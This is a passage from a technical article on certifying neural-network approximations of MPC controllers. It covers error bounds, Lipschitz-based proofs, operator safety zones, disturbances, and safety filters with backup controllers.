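If β is zero, the state converges to the equilibrium. Otherwise it ends up in a neighbourhood whose size depends on β. In both cases the condition must hold throughout a sublevel set of the optimal cost.

Wang and colleagues bound the excess cost using a lower bound on the optimal cost and an upper bound on the cost of the corrected plan. For the lower bound, they write the dynamics as differences of convex functions, which gives a convex relaxation, and split the domain where the relaxation is loose. For the upper bound, they fit an affine function above the costs at 165 random states in each subregion. With 99% confidence, this function bounds the cost for at least 95% of the states there.

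After 200 rounds, the computed β was zero over much of the region and positive mainly near the equilibrium. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove stability by itself, since a trajectory may pass through the exceptional states. Each confidence level also applies to only one subregion, so with 100 subregions the confidence that all the bounds hold can be as low as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

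### Building the tolerance in beforehand

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, reverse the order. They choose the largest tolerable input error ε first and design an MPC that is robust to it. They then train a network to stay within ε. If the plant can magnify a state difference by a factor L per step and an input error by L_u, the predicted and real states can differ after n steps by up to

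L_u ε (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

The planner keeps this distance from the state limits. It can also reserve room for external disturbances, model mismatch and measurement noise, as long as their combined effect is bounded.

The reserve can grow large over long horizons. For a drone that moves vertically, with L = 1.05, a tolerance of 3 newtons in a range of ±30 and a horizon of 30 steps, it takes up 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. Tube MPC can limit this growth by correcting deviations as they occur.

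The proof of the network's accuracy relies on a dense grid of training states. If the error is at most ε_D at every training state, and the MPC law and the network have Lipschitz constants L_MPC and L_NN, then the error at distance δ from a training state is at most

ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN)δ.

For a chemical reactor with four state variables, Alsmeier and colleagues allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the input range. This required 6,417,883 training states, with one within 0.006 of every state. Halving that distance would take about 16 times as many. On 16,000 states from test trajectories, the largest error was 0.0009, and no trajectory violated a constraint.

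Unlike the statistical proof of Wang and colleagues, this argument is deterministic, but some of its inputs are estimates. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L_MPC = 3.15 from the slopes at 10,000 points, and sampled slopes can only underestimate a Lipschitz constant. Some underestimation is tolerable because the trained network's largest error on the grid was only 0.0014. With this value in the formula, the bound of 0.05 would hold for any L_MPC up to 4.59, 45% above the estimate. The training state must also lie in the same smooth region of the MPC law as the state in question, which a dense grid alone does not ensure. The MILP for a linear plant and a ReLU policy needs neither the grid nor the Lipschitz constants.

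### What an operator can conclude

If all the assumptions hold, the bounds divide the state space into zones. The table uses the original scalar policy with the one-step baseline, the ball from the Lipschitz constant, and the ten-step survival bound.

| Size of x | What the bounds prove | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.370 | The state converges without breaking a limit | Use the learned policy |
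| 0.370 to 1.333 | Nothing | Use a backup, or try to certify a larger sublevel set |
| 1.333 to 2.139 | Only that the completion test with this baseline cannot certify the state | Use a backup, or try another baseline or method |
| above 2.139 | The learned policy breaks a limit within ten steps | Do not use the learned policy |

The two middle zones also contain states from which the policy works, since it converges from every state below 2. An operator who always uses a backup there gives up performance but not safety, provided that the backup works from those states. In the last zone, another controller may still succeed. For example, from x = 1.95, the network that levels off at ±0.95 breaks a limit within 20 steps, but the MPC law brings the state to zero.

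If the plant has disturbances, the engineer must treat them differently in the two bounds. An inner bound has to hold for every possible disturbance, while an outer bound has to include any state from which at least one possible disturbance avoids a violation. With disturbances of up to 0.15, the inner region can extend at most to 1.7, and the ten-step survival bound moves out from 2.139 to 2.43. Between 1.7 and 2.3 the outcome depends on the disturbances, so more computing time would not settle it.

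### Backup controllers and safety filters

A safety filter checks the learned input and, if necessary, replaces it before the actuator applies it. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) surveys several ways to keep learned controllers safe, including projections, predictive control and control barrier functions, which limit how fast the state may approach the edge of a safe set. A projection changes the learned input only as much as needed to keep it in a set of safe inputs. Schwan and colleagues point out that this requires solving a computationally demanding optimisation problem during operation.

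One filter allows the learned input if the next state is still feasible for the baseline MPC, and otherwise applies the MPC input. This keeps the system within its limits, but the state may never converge. For example, suppose the network that levels off at ±0.95 is combined with a baseline that has a ten-step horizon and is feasible up to 1.983. From 1.95, the network moves the state to 1.975. Its next input would lead to 2.0125, so the filter applies the MPC input and the state returns to 1.9625. The filter intervenes only at states above 1.955, and from there the MPC input leads to a state above 1.932. That is still above the network's tipping point of 1.9, so the network pushes the state outwards again. The state stays between 1.932 and 1.983 forever.

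The remedy is to keep the backup in control until the state enters a region where the learned policy is certain to converge. From 1.975, the backup needs nine steps if that region is |x| ≤ 1.3, but only five if the engineer has certified |x| ≤ 1.85. A larger inner bound therefore shortens the time the system relies on its backup.

An MPC backup must still compute its input within one sampling period. A controller can avoid this computation by storing the rest of the last feasible plan and following it whenever the learned policy cannot provide a new one. Wang and colleagues note that such methods need an initial feasible plan, and finding one may require solving the full MPC problem. If the starting state is known in advance, the engineer can solve that problem before switching the system on.
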